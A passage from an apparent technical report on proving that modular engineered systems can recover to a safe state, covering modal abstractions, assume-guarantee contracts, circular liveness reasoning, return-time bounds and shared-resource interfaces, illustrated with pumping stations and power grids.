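The over-approximate models that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend cannot show that return is possible, because a model's only way back may be a behaviour that the real system lacks. Their definition of a sound abstraction requires the abstract dynamics to cover all the real ones but allows extra behaviours.

Merging states is a common way to introduce transitions that the real system cannot make. Suppose a pumping station has a backup battery that holds up to five units of charge, and a restart takes three. To keep the model small, its builder merges the levels from one to five into a single state, "charged". Stations with at least three units can restart, so an over-approximate model includes a transition from "charged" to "running". A real station with two units left and no charger cannot make that transition. Godefroid, in *Reasoning about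 Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* (2003), notes that verification tools built on one-way abstraction can prove only properties that concern every run.

Engineers can still use over-approximation if they settle the choice in advance by designing the backup controller first and including it in the model. Whatever the model then leaves undetermined counts as a disturbance. They have to prove that every run under this controller reaches the safe set, and over-approximation is sound for claims about every run. Nigam and Talcott's definition of recovery within a deadline works this way, as does Dalrymple and colleagues' treatment of human behaviour, in which the verifier has to check every behaviour in a set.

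The reply is correct, but the resulting proof covers only one controller, so each new controller needs its own proof. It doesn't help someone building a module before its controller exists. An interface meant to support controllers that others design later has to describe the choices available to a controller as well as the outcomes.

The model should include every disturbance that can occur and only options that the controller has. It may include extra disturbances or omit some options. A strategy that succeeds in such a model also succeeds in reality, because it uses only real options and copes with every real disturbance.

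This rule needs one qualification, because enforceable return starts "from every reachable state". In the designs that ARIA and Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a backup takes over from a main controller that nobody has fully verified. If the model omits some of the main controller's options, it may also omit states from which the backup would have to recover. The interface therefore needs two lists of controller moves. One must include every move that any controller might make, for working out the reachable states. The other must include only moves that are certain to be available, for use in the recovery strategy.

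### Allowed moves and required moves

Modal transition systems, which Larsen and Thomsen introduced in the late 1980s, provide both lists. May transitions are those a module is allowed to have, and must transitions are those it is required to have. Every must transition is also a may transition. A real module refines the description if each of its transitions matches a may transition, each must transition matches one of its transitions, and the same conditions hold in the states that the matched transitions lead to.

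Godefroid gives a rule for assigning may and must transitions when merging states. The merged state gets a may transition if at least one of the original states has the transition, and a must transition only if all of them do. In the battery example, the state "charged" has a may transition to "running" but no must transition. Splitting "charged" into "low" (one or two units) and "high" (three to five) gives "high" a must transition to "running" and "low" neither kind.

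Checking a property on such a model can give three answers. For possible return, they follow from Godefroid's definitions:

- True, if every state that may transitions can reach has a path of must transitions to the safe set.
- False, if must transitions can reach a state from which no path of may transitions leads to the safe set.
- Unknown in all other cases.

The answers "true" and "false" carry over to the real system, while "unknown" means the model needs more detail. When the battery levels are merged, the "charged" state can make the answer "unknown" but never "true", because its only way back is a may transition. If the builder splits the levels and the interface also guarantees a charger that fills the battery, "low" has a must path to "running" through "high". According to Godefroid, three-valued checking takes no more computation than two ordinary checks.

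Larsen, Nyman and Wasowski (2007) point out in *Modal I/O Automata for Interface and Product Line Theories* that whether a move is required is separate from who decides it. Their example is a network client that may send packets and then wait for an acknowledgement. In the older interface automata theory, every output is allowed but not required, so a client that never sends anything also meets the description. Similarly, a pump controller that never restarts its pump would satisfy an interface that only allows "restart" as an output. Making "restart" a must (required) transition excludes that controller.

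The two distinctions together give four kinds of move, which play different parts in a proof of enforceable return.

| Who decides | Allowed but not required | Required |
|---|---|---|
| The controller | It may lead to states that need recovery, but the recovery strategy cannot use it. | The recovery strategy can use it. |
| Disturbances | The recovery strategy must cope with it. | The recovery strategy must cope with it, and a proof that return is not enforceable can use it. |

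The bottom right entry matters when a proof of recovery fails and an engineer wants to know whether the design or the model is at fault. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) presents abstractions that can both prove and disprove claims about what each player can enforce. Traditional conservative abstractions can establish winning strategies for only one of the two players.

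### Comparing a module with its description

Ordinary methods of comparing two systems can miss differences in control. Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998), give an example with two processes and two variables, which we can picture as switches. In one version, each process controls its own switch and can turn it on but not off. In another, the second process sets both switches while both are off. The switches can go through the same sequences of positions in both versions. But in the second version, the first process can't make sure its switch comes on, because the other process can keep both off.

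Alternating simulation is a comparison that takes control into account. It works like a game with four steps per round. To check that a real valve lives up to the model in its interface, an engineer would need to establish the following for each pair of corresponding states:

1. Take any move that the controller has in the model.
2. The real valve must offer the controller a matching move.
3. Take any disturbance that can then occur in the real valve.
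4. The model must contain a matching disturbance, and the two resulting states must look alike and pass the same test.

Steps 1 and 2 ensure that the model does not overstate the controller's options, and steps 3 and 4 ensure that it does not understate the disturbances. A replacement valve with an extra hand crank and a grit filter would pass. A valve without a release mechanism would fail at step 2, and one that could jam in a new way would fail at step 4.

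Alur and colleagues showed that this comparison takes polynomial time for finite systems, and that the controller can enforce in the real system whatever it can enforce in the model. So if it can reach the safe set from a state of the model, it can also reach it from the corresponding real state. To cover an unverified main controller too, the same correspondence between states must match every real step with a step in the model, including moves that the recovery strategy never uses.

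The direction of comparison matters especially for inputs. Chakrabarti, de Alfaro and colleagues observe in *Synchronous and Bidirectional Component Interfaces* (2002) that the traditional definitions treat inputs and outputs alike, so a replacement may accept fewer inputs than the original. A new pump that ignored the restart command could pass such a test and then deadlock the system. Under the alternating version, a replacement must accept every input the original accepted and may not produce new outputs.

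### Interface automata and optimistic compatibility

An interface automaton describes the order in which a module can accept inputs and produce outputs. Unlike many other models, it doesn't require the module to accept every input at all times. Two modules running together reach an illegal state when one produces an output that the other cannot accept. They are compatible if at least one environment would keep them out of illegal states. This definition is optimistic, since a pessimistic one would reject any pair that can reach an illegal state. Composing the two modules produces a new interface with an assumption about which environments keep them out of illegal states.

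Larsen and colleagues extend their client example with a link layer below the client that retransmits lost packets. After repeated losses, the link layer may query the hardware to check whether the connection is up. If the hardware returns "down", the link layer logs the fault and reports a failure. The client cannot accept that report, so the pair of client and link layer enters an illegal state. Once the hardware has returned "down", no environment can prevent the illegal state, because logging and reporting are internal to the pair. The composition algorithm therefore works backwards from the illegal state, removing every state from which the pair could reach it by its own steps. The remaining interface works as long as the hardware never returns "down".

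Chakrabarti and colleagues derive a different kind of assumption for a counter connected to an adder. The counter counts down from three to zero unless a reset signal sends it back to three, and the adder cannot accept a zero. The reset must therefore already be on by the time the counter reaches one. Their algorithm adds a requirement that the environment turn on the reset for the next clock tick whenever the counter is at two.

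Both pairs are compatible in the optimistic sense, but they differ in whether anyone can ensure that the assumption holds. The designer of another module can arrange for the reset to arrive on time. Nobody can guarantee that the hardware connection will stay up if it can fail by itself, so assuming a cooperative environment there means assuming that a disturbance won't happen. For recovery, optimism is justified only about inputs that some controller decides, so an interface has to mark which inputs these are. Avoiding illegal states also isn't enough for recovery, because two modules that never do anything avoid them without recovering.

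### What the controller can see

The marking procedure assumes that the controller knows the current state. Suppose a different valve can jam with its stem either too far in or too far out. Pulling frees the valve if the stem is too far in, and pushing frees it if the stem is too far out. The wrong action shears the stem, and the valve can never open again.

The operator can always free the valve if a sensor shows the stem's position. Without the sensor, both jams look the same, so any strategy must begin with the same action in both, and whichever action it is will ruin the valve in one of them. The marking procedure would still mark both jams, because each has an action that works, and would wrongly classify return as enforceable. When the controller cannot tell some states apart, return is enforceable from them only if a single strategy works in all of them.

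The interface therefore has to list which states the controller can tell apart. The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. If the wrong action did no harm, the operator could pull and then push, and would not need a sensor.

Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited* (1997), added limited observation to module checking by dividing a module's variables into readable and hidden ones. The environment cannot see the hidden variables, so it must make the same decisions after any two histories that differ only in those variables. This limits the harm it can do and makes the module's task easier. In recovery problems, the controller often has the limited view instead, which makes its task harder.

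Kupferman and Vardi proved that when observation is limited, the time needed for checking can grow exponentially with the size of the system, even for a fixed CTL formula. Their proof uses a known result about games in which a player who sees only part of the state tries to reach a target whatever the opponent does. A backup controller with incomplete sensors faces the same problem. The standard approach is to track the set of states consistent with everything the controller has observed. A system with k states has up to 2^k − 1 such sets, so the thirteen joint states of the two pumping stations with a shared generator would give up to 8,191. Because the number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of modules, Kupferman and Vardi call the problem "rather intractable".

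*Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio) extends the may/must distinction from transitions to strategies, which gives upper and lower estimates of what an agent with a limited view can achieve. A proof of recovery would use the lower estimate. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone) proves that models with limited observation have abstractions with full observation that preserve three-valued answers. An engineer can check the easier, full-observation model first and refine it if the answer is "unknown".

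What a controller needs to observe also limits how far an interface can be simplified. Compositional methods hide signals that no other module uses. This preserves possible return, but a backup controller designed later may need one of the hidden signals. For example, if no module currently reads the sensor on the valve stem, a simplified interface could omit it, and the new controller would then have no safe way to free the valve.

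## Assumptions, guarantees and return times

An exact interface can be as large as the module it describes, so engineers usually use contracts, which state only an assumption about a module's inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which builds proofs from these contracts, works well for showing that a system stays inside a safe set. Proving recovery takes more care, because the contracts of two modules can each guarantee recovery by assuming that the other module recovers.

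### Certified machines and certified wiring

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) develops a version for modular models. Its basic module is a Moore machine, which has sets of states, inputs and outputs, and two functions. The update function u takes the current state and an input to the next state, and the view function v takes the current state to an output. Since the output depends only on the current state, an input can't affect it until the next step.

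To certify a machine, an engineer chooses a condition φ for safe states, an assumption α on inputs and a guarantee γ on outputs. The machine is certified if, for every state s and input i,

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i)),

φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

If the current state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is also safe. A safe state also produces an output that meets the guarantee.

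A lens describes the wiring between modules using two functions. The function w computes the whole system's outputs from the modules' outputs, and w♯ computes the modules' inputs from the modules' outputs and the whole system's inputs. A Moore machine has the same form, since its view function carries information outwards and its update function carries it inwards. Capucci and Myers therefore treat machines as lenses too, so connecting modules amounts to composing lenses.

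The wiring needs a certificate of its own. Let module k have the assumption αₖ and guarantee γₖ, and let α and γ be the contract for the whole system. For all module outputs o and outside inputs i, the wiring must satisfy two conditions:

- If o meets every γₖ and i meets α, then the inputs w♯(o, i) meet every αₖ.
- If o meets every γₖ, then the system output w(o) meets γ.

The composition rule states that certified modules joined by certified wiring form a certified system. Writing ∥ for modules side by side and ∘ for applying the wiring W to them, the rule is

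if W is certified and each Mₖ is certified for (φₖ, αₖ, γₖ),

then W ∘ (M₁ ∥ … ∥ Mₙ) is certified for (φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, α, γ).

The wiring conditions mention only contracts, not states or updates, so the proof survives any change inside a module that still meets its contract.

The same rule applies when the update returns a set of possible next states, a probability distribution or a rate of change, provided the modeller also defines what it means for such a change to be safe.

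### Two pumping stations in cascade

Suppose station A takes water from a river and pumps it to station B, which pumps it on to a town. Each station has a tank and pumps out half its contents every hour. If A's tank holds *x* cubic metres and receives *a* from the river, an hour later it holds *x*/2 + *a*. If B's tank holds *y*, an hour later it holds *y*/2 + *m*, where *m* = *x*/2 is the flow from A.

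| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: hourly inflow | 100 to 200 m³ | 90 to 210 m³ |
| Safe tank contents | 200 to 400 m³ | 180 to 420 m³ |
| Guarantee: hourly outflow | 100 to 200 m³ | 90 to 210 m³ |

Each contract takes a line of arithmetic to check. From the lowest safe level and inflow, A's tank goes to 200/2 + 100 = 200, and from the highest safe level and inflow, it goes to 400/2 + 200 = 400. For B, the same sums give 180/2 + 90 = 180 and 420/2 + 210 = 420.

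Suppose the contract for the pair assumes that the river supplies 100 to 200 m³ an hour and guarantees the town at least 90. The connections must then pass three tests. The assumption about the river must imply A's assumption, which it does because the ranges are equal. A's guarantee must imply B's assumption, which it does because A guarantees 100 to 200 and B assumes 90 to 210. B's guarantee must imply the guarantee to the town, which it does because B guarantees at least 90. The composition rule therefore shows that both tanks stay within their safe ranges as long as the river supplies 100 to 200 m³ an hour. If a replacement for A guaranteed only 80 m³ an hour, the second test would fail, and the engineer would know to examine the connection between A and B.

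### Carrying a certificate to a more detailed model

A second rule lets an engineer certify a simple model and apply the result to a detailed one. It needs a map σ from detailed states to simple states and a matching translation of inputs and outputs. Updating the detailed model and then simplifying must give the same state as simplifying first and then updating, and the outputs must also agree. If the simple model is certified with the safe condition φ, the detailed model is certified with the condition that φ holds of σ(s), where s is the detailed state.

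Suppose A's tank really has two chambers. The pump draws half the contents of each, and three quarters of the inflow goes to the first. An hour later, the chambers hold x₁/2 + 3a/4 and x₂/2 + a/4. Their sum is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + a, as in the simple model, so σ can add the two levels. The rule shows that the total stays between 200 and 400 m³, but it gives no separate limit for either chamber because the simple model only tracks the total.

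Libkind and Myers (2025) set out the framework behind this rule in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. They observe that the two standard categorical treatments of composition leave out maps between systems, such as simplifications, trajectories and Lyapunov functions (which are used to prove stability). In their framework, maps between modules can combine along the same wiring as the modules. An engineer can therefore simplify each module separately and connect the simplified versions, provided the maps agree at the interfaces.

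### Why these certificates do not show recovery

Both conditions for a certified machine apply only when it starts in a safe state, so they don't restrict what it does from an unsafe one. Suppose station A's tank reaches 500 m³. With an inflow of 150, it is back at 400 an hour later. If a float switch is added that shuts the station down for good whenever the level exceeds 400, the station keeps the same certificate, because the switch never operates in a safe state, but it can no longer recover. Both versions of the station satisfy the contract, so the contract isn't enough to prove that a station will return to a safe state.

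Choosing a larger φ might get around this. A system has possible return if it always stays among the states from which it can still reach safety, and the composition rule can prove that a system stays in a set. However, the rule builds the system's condition by joining one condition per module, and the recoverable states of a system don't always have that form. In the standoff over the shared generator and main, station A can wait with the generator reserved, or station B with the main reserved, without harm, but if both do so at once, the system can no longer reach safety. Any pair of separate conditions that allows both kinds of waiting also allows the standoff.

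Capucci and Myers also have a quantitative version for differential equations, which certifies convergence towards an equilibrium. The yes-or-no version certifies only that a system stays safe, and they present it as a method for safety problems.

### Circular recovery promises

A recovery contract needs a different kind of guarantee, such as "after any stop, the station runs again". In the rest of this section, each station includes its own control software, so the guarantee must hold on every run that meets the assumption. If the assumptions hold under all possible disturbances, these guarantees establish enforceable return.

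Suppose now that each station's pump can start only with pressurized water from the other station. Each station's contract assumes that the other station is running and guarantees a restart. Both contracts are true, and a station that stops while the other keeps running will recover. If both stop, neither can restart, even though each station's guarantee appears to supply what the other's contract assumes.

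In *Composing Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1993) studied when such reasoning is valid. Their Composition Principle allows a proof that a system meets its contract if each component meets its own contract, the components' guarantees together imply the system's guarantee, and the system's assumption and the components' guarantees together imply every component's assumption. They point out that the argument is circular, because it uses the guarantees to establish the assumptions and vice versa.

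When two modules each rely on the other's guarantee, the property being guaranteed determines whether this circular reasoning is valid. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives an example with two processes that control one variable each, c and d, both initially 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other copies c into d. The first keeps c at 0 if d always stays 0, and the second keeps d at 0 if c always stays 0. Together they do keep both variables at 0. The same reasoning fails when the property is "eventually 1" instead of "always 0". Each process still meets its contract, since c will become 1 if d becomes 1 and stays there, and the same holds for d with respect to c. But together the processes leave both variables at 0 forever.

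The "always" version works because, if any guarantee were broken, one process would have to break its guarantee first. At that moment the other process would not yet have broken its own, so the first process's assumption would still hold and its contract would rule out the breach. This argument doesn't apply to "eventually", because never reaching 1 is a failure that doesn't happen at any particular moment. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

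The composition rule for Moore machines relies on the same induction over time. If all modules are in safe states, their current outputs meet their guarantees. The wiring condition then ensures that their current inputs meet their assumptions, so their next states are also safe. The argument holds even when the wiring contains loops, because outputs depend only on current states. Recovery starts from an unsafe state, so the induction has no base case.

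Abadi and Lamport's main theorem in the 1993 paper requires a contract's assumptions to be safety properties, but its guarantees may include liveness. Station A may guarantee that it will restart, assuming that its supply voltage stays within range, and a neighbour may guarantee that range. The theorem doesn't allow A to assume that station B will eventually restart. An interface should therefore separate the conditions that must stay true during a recovery from the events that the module is waiting for.

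### Return-time bounds and restart order

Adding times to the recovery contracts exposes the circle. Suppose A takes up to 10 minutes to restart once B is running, and B takes up to 15 minutes once A is running. Let T_A and T_B be their return-time bounds, measured from the moment both stop. To be valid, the bounds would need to satisfy

T_A ≥ T_B + 10 and T_B ≥ T_A + 15.

Together these give T_A ≥ T_A + 25, which no finite T_A satisfies. Neither of the original contracts stated how long the other station might take, so the problem did not show up in them.

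A repair is to give one station a way to start by itself. Suppose B gets a diesel pump that lets it restart within 30 minutes of any stop. Suppose also that a third station, C, needs pressure from both A and B and takes up to 20 minutes to start. If every station waits only for stations earlier in a fixed order, the bounds follow from

Tₖ = dₖ + (the largest Tⱼ among the stations that k needs),

where dₖ is station k's own start-up time, and the second term is zero for a station that needs no other.

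| Station | Needs | Start-up time | Return-time bound | Must then stay running for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Its own diesel pump | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| A | Pressure from B | 10 min | 40 min | 20 min |
| C | Pressure from A and B | 20 min | 60 min | No minimum |

If all three stations stop, they are all running again within an hour. The proof depends on the last column, because if B could stop again 5 minutes after restarting, A might never get the 10 minutes of pressure it needs. B must therefore keep running until C has started, which takes up to 10 + 20 = 30 minutes. A recovery contract needs to cover how long a module can support others as well as how soon it returns.

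The calculation also limits what has to be rechecked after a change. If B's start-up time rises to 35 minutes, every bound rises by 5 minutes, and engineers only need to check that A and C can wait that long. If an engineer modifies B so that it needs pressure from C, the order has a cycle and the calculation has no solution.

Power grids have to be restarted in order. Most large power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any, and they normally take it from the grid. After a complete blackout, the grid can't supply it. Operators therefore begin a "black start" with units that can start independently, such as suitably equipped hydroelectric plants or diesel generators. These units energise a few lines and help restart larger stations, which then help restart others. If every station's contract stated only that it restarts when the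 grid is live, all the contracts could be true and the grid could still remain without power. The contracts must also state which stations can start independently and what each of the others needs.

A fixed order is simple but sometimes too strict, because the best order may depend on what has failed. A ranking is more flexible and assigns a whole number to each state, with zero for safe states. From every other state, an event that lowers the number must eventually occur, and no event may raise it. For the three stations restarting after a blackout, the number of stopped stations is a valid ranking. In the original circular pair, the state with both stations stopped has rank 2, and no event lowers it.

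A ranking proves that the system eventually returns, but does not limit how long that takes. If each decrease in rank also has a maximum duration, the ranking gives a bound on the return time, although the bound may be loose. For example, three decreases of at most 30 minutes each give a bound of 90 minutes, compared with 60 from the detailed calculation.

### Circular dependence that is sound

Modules in some systems depend on each other and still always make progress. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) gives the example of a processor with several execution units. Sometimes the instruction in unit A needs a result from unit B, and sometimes B needs one from A, so neither unit can always come first.

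McMillan's solution is to order the claims by time. To prove a claim about module A at time t, an engineer may assume the corresponding claim about B only for times up to t − 1. If an arrow is drawn from each assumption to the claim it helps prove, every cycle must contain at least one arrow with this one-step delay. Under this rule, each claim becomes a temporal logic formula that a model checker can test.

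The rule correctly blocks the false proof for the two pumping stations. Suppose both are stopped at time 0, and the claim for each is "if this station is stopped at time t, it will run again later". Whichever arrow has the delay, one station's claim at time 0 must hold without relying on the other's, and this fails because neither station can restart alone. The rule would accept a different design in which a single repair crew visits stations in the order they stopped, with A first if they stop together. Each station may then sometimes have to wait for the other, but never when the other stopped later.

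McMillan tested the method on Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order. An instruction waits in a slot called a reservation station until its operands (the values it needs) arrive. McMillan proved together that the operands always arrive eventually and that every waiting instruction eventually produces its result. The two claims depend on each other, because operands arrive only after earlier instructions produce them, and an instruction needs its operands to produce a result. This circular reasoning is sound because the instruction that produces a value always enters the processor at least one time unit before the one that uses it, so the dependency between them has a delay.

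The proof covered any number of registers, reservation stations and execution units. It needed five model-checking runs with at most 20 state variables each, and took 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. It also needed fairness assumptions about the arbiters, the circuits that decide which unit gets a shared connection. In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) used the PVS proof system to verify that one of McMillan's rules for assume-guarantee reasoning is sound.

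If a proof rule is sound, a successful proof can be trusted, but a failed proof doesn't show that the system is stuck. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning*, by Namjoshi and Trefler, shows that several sound circular rules cannot prove some true properties, and gives a circular rule without this limitation. *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning for Omega-Regular Systems and Specifications*, by Chaki and Gurfinkel, shows that its non-circular rule is incomplete when assumptions can describe only infinite behaviours, while its circular rule remains complete.

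### Computing contracts with deadlines

The methods so far require someone to supply the contracts. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute them for discrete-time systems. These contracts can require a module to stay in a set, to be in a target set at exactly step N, or to reach the target set by step N.

The method treats the influence of neighbouring modules as a disturbance. For each module, it computes the largest disturbance under which the module still meets its goal, which Monir and colleagues call its resilience. This becomes the module's assumption, which the algorithm translates into a limit on the neighbours' states and adds to their goals. The neighbours may now tolerate less disturbance, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until nothing changes. If it stops, the resulting contracts are correct. For two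 modules, the assumptions are also the largest possible among those that bound the disturbance's size by a single number.

A small case shows how this handles mutual dependence. Suppose two modules each have a deviation that starts at up to 8 and must be at most 2 after three steps. At each step a module halves its own deviation and adds 0.05 times its neighbour's. Without the neighbour, the deviation would fall from 8 to 1. A disturbance of at most ε per step adds at most (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)ε, so the module meets its goal if

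1 + 1.75ε ≤ 2, or ε ≤ 0.57.

The neighbour must therefore keep its deviation below 0.57/0.05, or about 11.4, which it does from the start. The same calculation works in the other direction, so the algorithm stops with a valid pair of contracts. Each contract assumes only that the other module stays within a limit, not that it reaches its target. This assumption is a safety property, as Abadi and Lamport's theorem requires.

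The method can also reject systems that recover. If the coupling is 0.1 instead of 0.05, each module needs its neighbour's deviation to stay below 5.7, but the deviation may start at 8, so the algorithm finds no contract that covers the full range of starting states. Yet if both deviations start at 8, each is multiplied by 0.6 at every step and reaches 1.73 after three steps, which meets the goal. The method rejects this system because a contract sets one limit for the whole period and does not account for the neighbour's recovery. An interface with a separate limit for each step would avoid this.

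Monir and colleagues tested their algorithm on linear examples and on a model of a small direct-current power grid. In one linear example, two coupled modules reached their targets at exactly the third step, as required. The grid had two controllable sources and three loads, and each of its five voltages had to be within 45 volts of 450 at step 15. The algorithm found an assumption for every unit, and in four simulations from random starting values, all the voltages were within range by then.

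These results concern recovery from moderate deviations. Because each contract limits the neighbours from the first step, it doesn't apply after a blackout that takes every unit far outside its limit. For targets that a module may reach at any step up to N, Monir and colleagues had to estimate the first resilience value by sampling, with 95% confidence in their example, so those contracts aren't fully proved. Monir and colleagues leave the design of controllers that meet the contracts to future work.

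### Separating safety from progress

A complementary approach makes safety independent of recovery promises. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine et al., 2026) applies it to systems with two layers of control. A planner sends a new command at regular intervals, and a faster controller carries it out in continuous time. The controller keeps the system inside the safe set whatever the planner commands. Reaching the goal requires both layers, because the planner assumes that the controller follows its commands closely, and the controller assumes that successive commands don't differ too much.

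Takayama and colleagues avoid the circularity of the pair of stations by putting the dependencies in order. The planner limits how much its commands change, without assuming anything about how well the controller follows them. The controller can then guarantee that it will come close to each command before the next one arrives. This keeps the planner's prediction errors small, so the planner can guarantee progress towards the goal. The proof is by induction over the intervals between commands.

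The order depends on the interval between commands being at least as long as the controller's settling time, so the interface has to state both. In their example, a battery and a supercapacitor (a device that stores less energy but responds faster) share a direct-current connection. The planner sent commands every 0.5 seconds, and the proved bound on the settling time was 0.43 seconds. In simulation, the controller settled in about 0.23 seconds, the voltage stayed between 400.0 and 400.3 volts, within its limits of 380 and 420, and the battery reached its target charge after about 3.8 seconds.

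If the planner can't find a valid command, it repeats the previous one. The system remains safe, but progress towards the goal stops until the planner finds a valid command. This is useful for a backup controller, since a planner failure delays recovery without causing new damage. But the safety proof assumes that the system starts inside the safe set, and the simulation started only 0.3 volts from the target voltage. The framework shows how to reach a goal while staying safe. It would apply to recovery from an unsafe state only if the engineer could find a larger set that the fast controller can keep the system inside throughout the return.

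### Extending certified wiring to recovery

Capucci and Myers plan to extend their rules beyond staying in a set to ω-regular properties, a broad class of conditions on infinite runs that includes being in the safe set infinitely often. They would connect the system to an automaton that tracks progress towards the property, then use supermartingale certificates, which involve a quantity whose expected value never rises. They note that such certificates can also be expressed on the original system without the automaton, which might allow engineers to build them module by module. They believe the theory will extend this way but haven't yet shown it.

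Such an extension could certify that a system returns on every run once its controllers are fixed. It would not by itself cover possible return, because ω-regular properties concern one run at a time.

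## Accounting for shared resources

A return-time bound limits how long a module takes to recover, but not the resources it uses while recovering. Two pumping stations that can each recover on time separately may be unable to do so together if they depend on the same fuel or power. To rule out such conflicts, each module's interface must include its demand for each resource it shares with other modules.

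### Fuel and power

Shared resources are either consumable or reusable. *Resource Model*, from the documentation of PLEXIL, a language for writing plans that automated systems carry out, illustrates the difference with a battery and a fuse. A device counts against the fuse's power rating only while it is on, but the energy it takes from the battery is not returned when it switches off. Fuel and spare parts are consumable like the battery's energy, while generator capacity and repair crews are reusable like the fuse's rating.

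Suppose stations A and B share a store of 10 litres of fuel, and each restart uses 6 litres. If both stop, only one can restart, because two restarts need 12 litres. Waiting or changing the order makes no difference. Even if only one station ever stops, it can restart only once, because the first restart leaves 4 litres. If modules may fail any number of times, the interfaces must therefore also cover resupply.

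Now suppose that fuel is plentiful but the generator supplies only 10 kW, and each restart draws 6 kW for 5 minutes. The stations can't restart at the same time, but they can take turns and finish at minutes 5 and 10. If station A suffers permanent damage after 8 minutes without its pump, it has to restart first. If both stations have this limit, whichever restarts second is permanently damaged. Comparing total energy would miss this problem, since two restarts take 60 kilowatt-minutes and the generator can supply 80 in 8 minutes. The interface has to expose how much power a restart draws, for how long, and how long the station can go without its pump.

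### Numbers, curves and menus

The simplest interface gives one number per resource. For fuel, "6 litres" is enough if there is only one way to restart. For power, "6 kW" is safe but crude, because adding the peaks of two stations gives 12 kW and rejects the pair even if they could take turns.

A demand curve solves this by giving the draw at each moment after a restart begins. If d_A and d_B are the two curves and the restarts begin at times s_A and s_B, the generator can supply both when

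d_A(t − s_A) + d_B(t − s_B) ≤ 10 for every time t.

The two stations meet this condition if their restarts begin at least 5 minutes apart. But a curve describes only one way to recover.

A menu lists several recovery options. Suppose each station can restart quickly, using 6 litres and taking 5 minutes, or slowly, using 4 litres and taking 15. If both stations stop and the store holds 10 litres, the combinations are as follows.

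| Station A | Station B | Fuel needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 12 litres | Not enough fuel |
| Fast | Slow | 10 litres | A returns after 5 minutes, B after 15 |
| Slow | Fast | 10 litres | B returns after 5 minutes, A after 15 |
| Slow | Slow | 8 litres | Both return after 15 minutes |

If the interfaces had listed only the fastest plans, the check would have wrongly concluded that the stations cannot both recover.

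*Interface Modeling for Quality and Resource Management* (Hendriks, Geilen and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such menus. Each entry lists a module's input and output, the resources it requires and provides, and the quality of the result. The main example is a system that shrinks video streams for displays in an operating theatre. One processor handles up to 300 million pixels per second. A high-definition stream uses 171 million of these at 60 frames per second, 145 million at 30 and 136 million at 20. One processor can therefore handle two streams at 30 frames per second, which need 290 million, but not two at 60, which need 342 million, or one at 60 and one at 20, which need 307 million.

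One entry dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect, as "4 litres in 15 minutes" dominates "7 litres in 15 minutes". Engineers can delete dominated entries before combining menus, provided that replacing an entry with a better one never makes a combination worse. Hendriks and colleagues give the precise condition. Twenty stations with two plans each have about a million combinations. But if fuel comes in whole litres, and only the total fuel and the time of the last return matter, a pruned menu for a 10-litre store has at most 11 entries, however many stations it covers.

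A menu also has to show who or what determines the choice. In the hospital system, the user or a resource manager can select the output, but the incoming video determines how much bandwidth the link needs. Similarly, if the weather determines whether a restart takes 4 litres or 6, a proof of enforceable return has to allow for 6 litres.

### Resource interfaces

A module's demands may also depend on what happens during the recovery. Resource interfaces cover this by attaching a number to each of a module's states, such as the power it draws there. Stoelinga (2005), who developed this approach with Luca de Alfaro, Tom Henzinger and Arindam Chakrabarti, describes the interfaces as games between a system and its environment. As with interface automata, two modules are compatible if some environment meets all their assumptions. For a limit on peak power, the check works as follows:

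1. Form the joint states of the modules and add up the power drawn in each.
2. Delete every joint state whose total exceeds the supply.
3. Delete every state from which the environment can't prevent a move into a deleted state, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Accept the combination if the starting state remains.

For the two stations, step 2 deletes the state in which both pumps are starting, because that state needs 12 kW. If an outside scheduler decides when each station may start, it can keep the system out of that state, so the stations are compatible. If each station starts its own pump without waiting for permission, no environment can prevent both from starting at once, and step 3 eventually deletes the initial state. Repeating the check with different limits gives the smallest sufficient supply, which is 6 kW with a scheduler and 12 kW without one.

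For a consumable resource, the question is how much the system needs at the outset. Let c(s) be the fuel burnt in state s, with a negative value for resupply. The smallest sufficient store E(s) then satisfies

E(s) = max(0, c(s) + E(s′)),

where s′ is the next state with the smallest E if the controller chooses, and the one with the largest E if a disturbance does. The calculation starts with E = 0 everywhere and repeats until the values settle. If each station fails once, the result is 12 litres with only fast restarts and 8 with the full menu. If the stations can fail without limit and nobody refills the store, the values grow forever, so no finite store is enough.

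Staying within a limit isn't enough for recovery, and neither is avoiding illegal states, so the check must also require the system to reach its safe set.

### Petri nets and home spaces

A Petri net is a natural model of counted resources. It consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A marking m gives the number of tokens in each place. If a transition removes the tokens in(t) and adds out(t), it can fire when m contains at least in(t), and the new marking is

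m′ = m − in(t) + out(t).

Station A, with only the fast restart, has three transitions:

*running A* → *stopped A*

*stopped A* + 6 *fuel* + 6 *power* → *starting A*

*starting A* → *running A* + 6 *power*

Station B has the same three transitions and its own places, except for *fuel* and *power*, which it shares with A. A restart returns its power tokens but not its fuel tokens. The net shows that the stations must take turns, but it doesn't show that the second restart ends at minute 10, because it has no durations.

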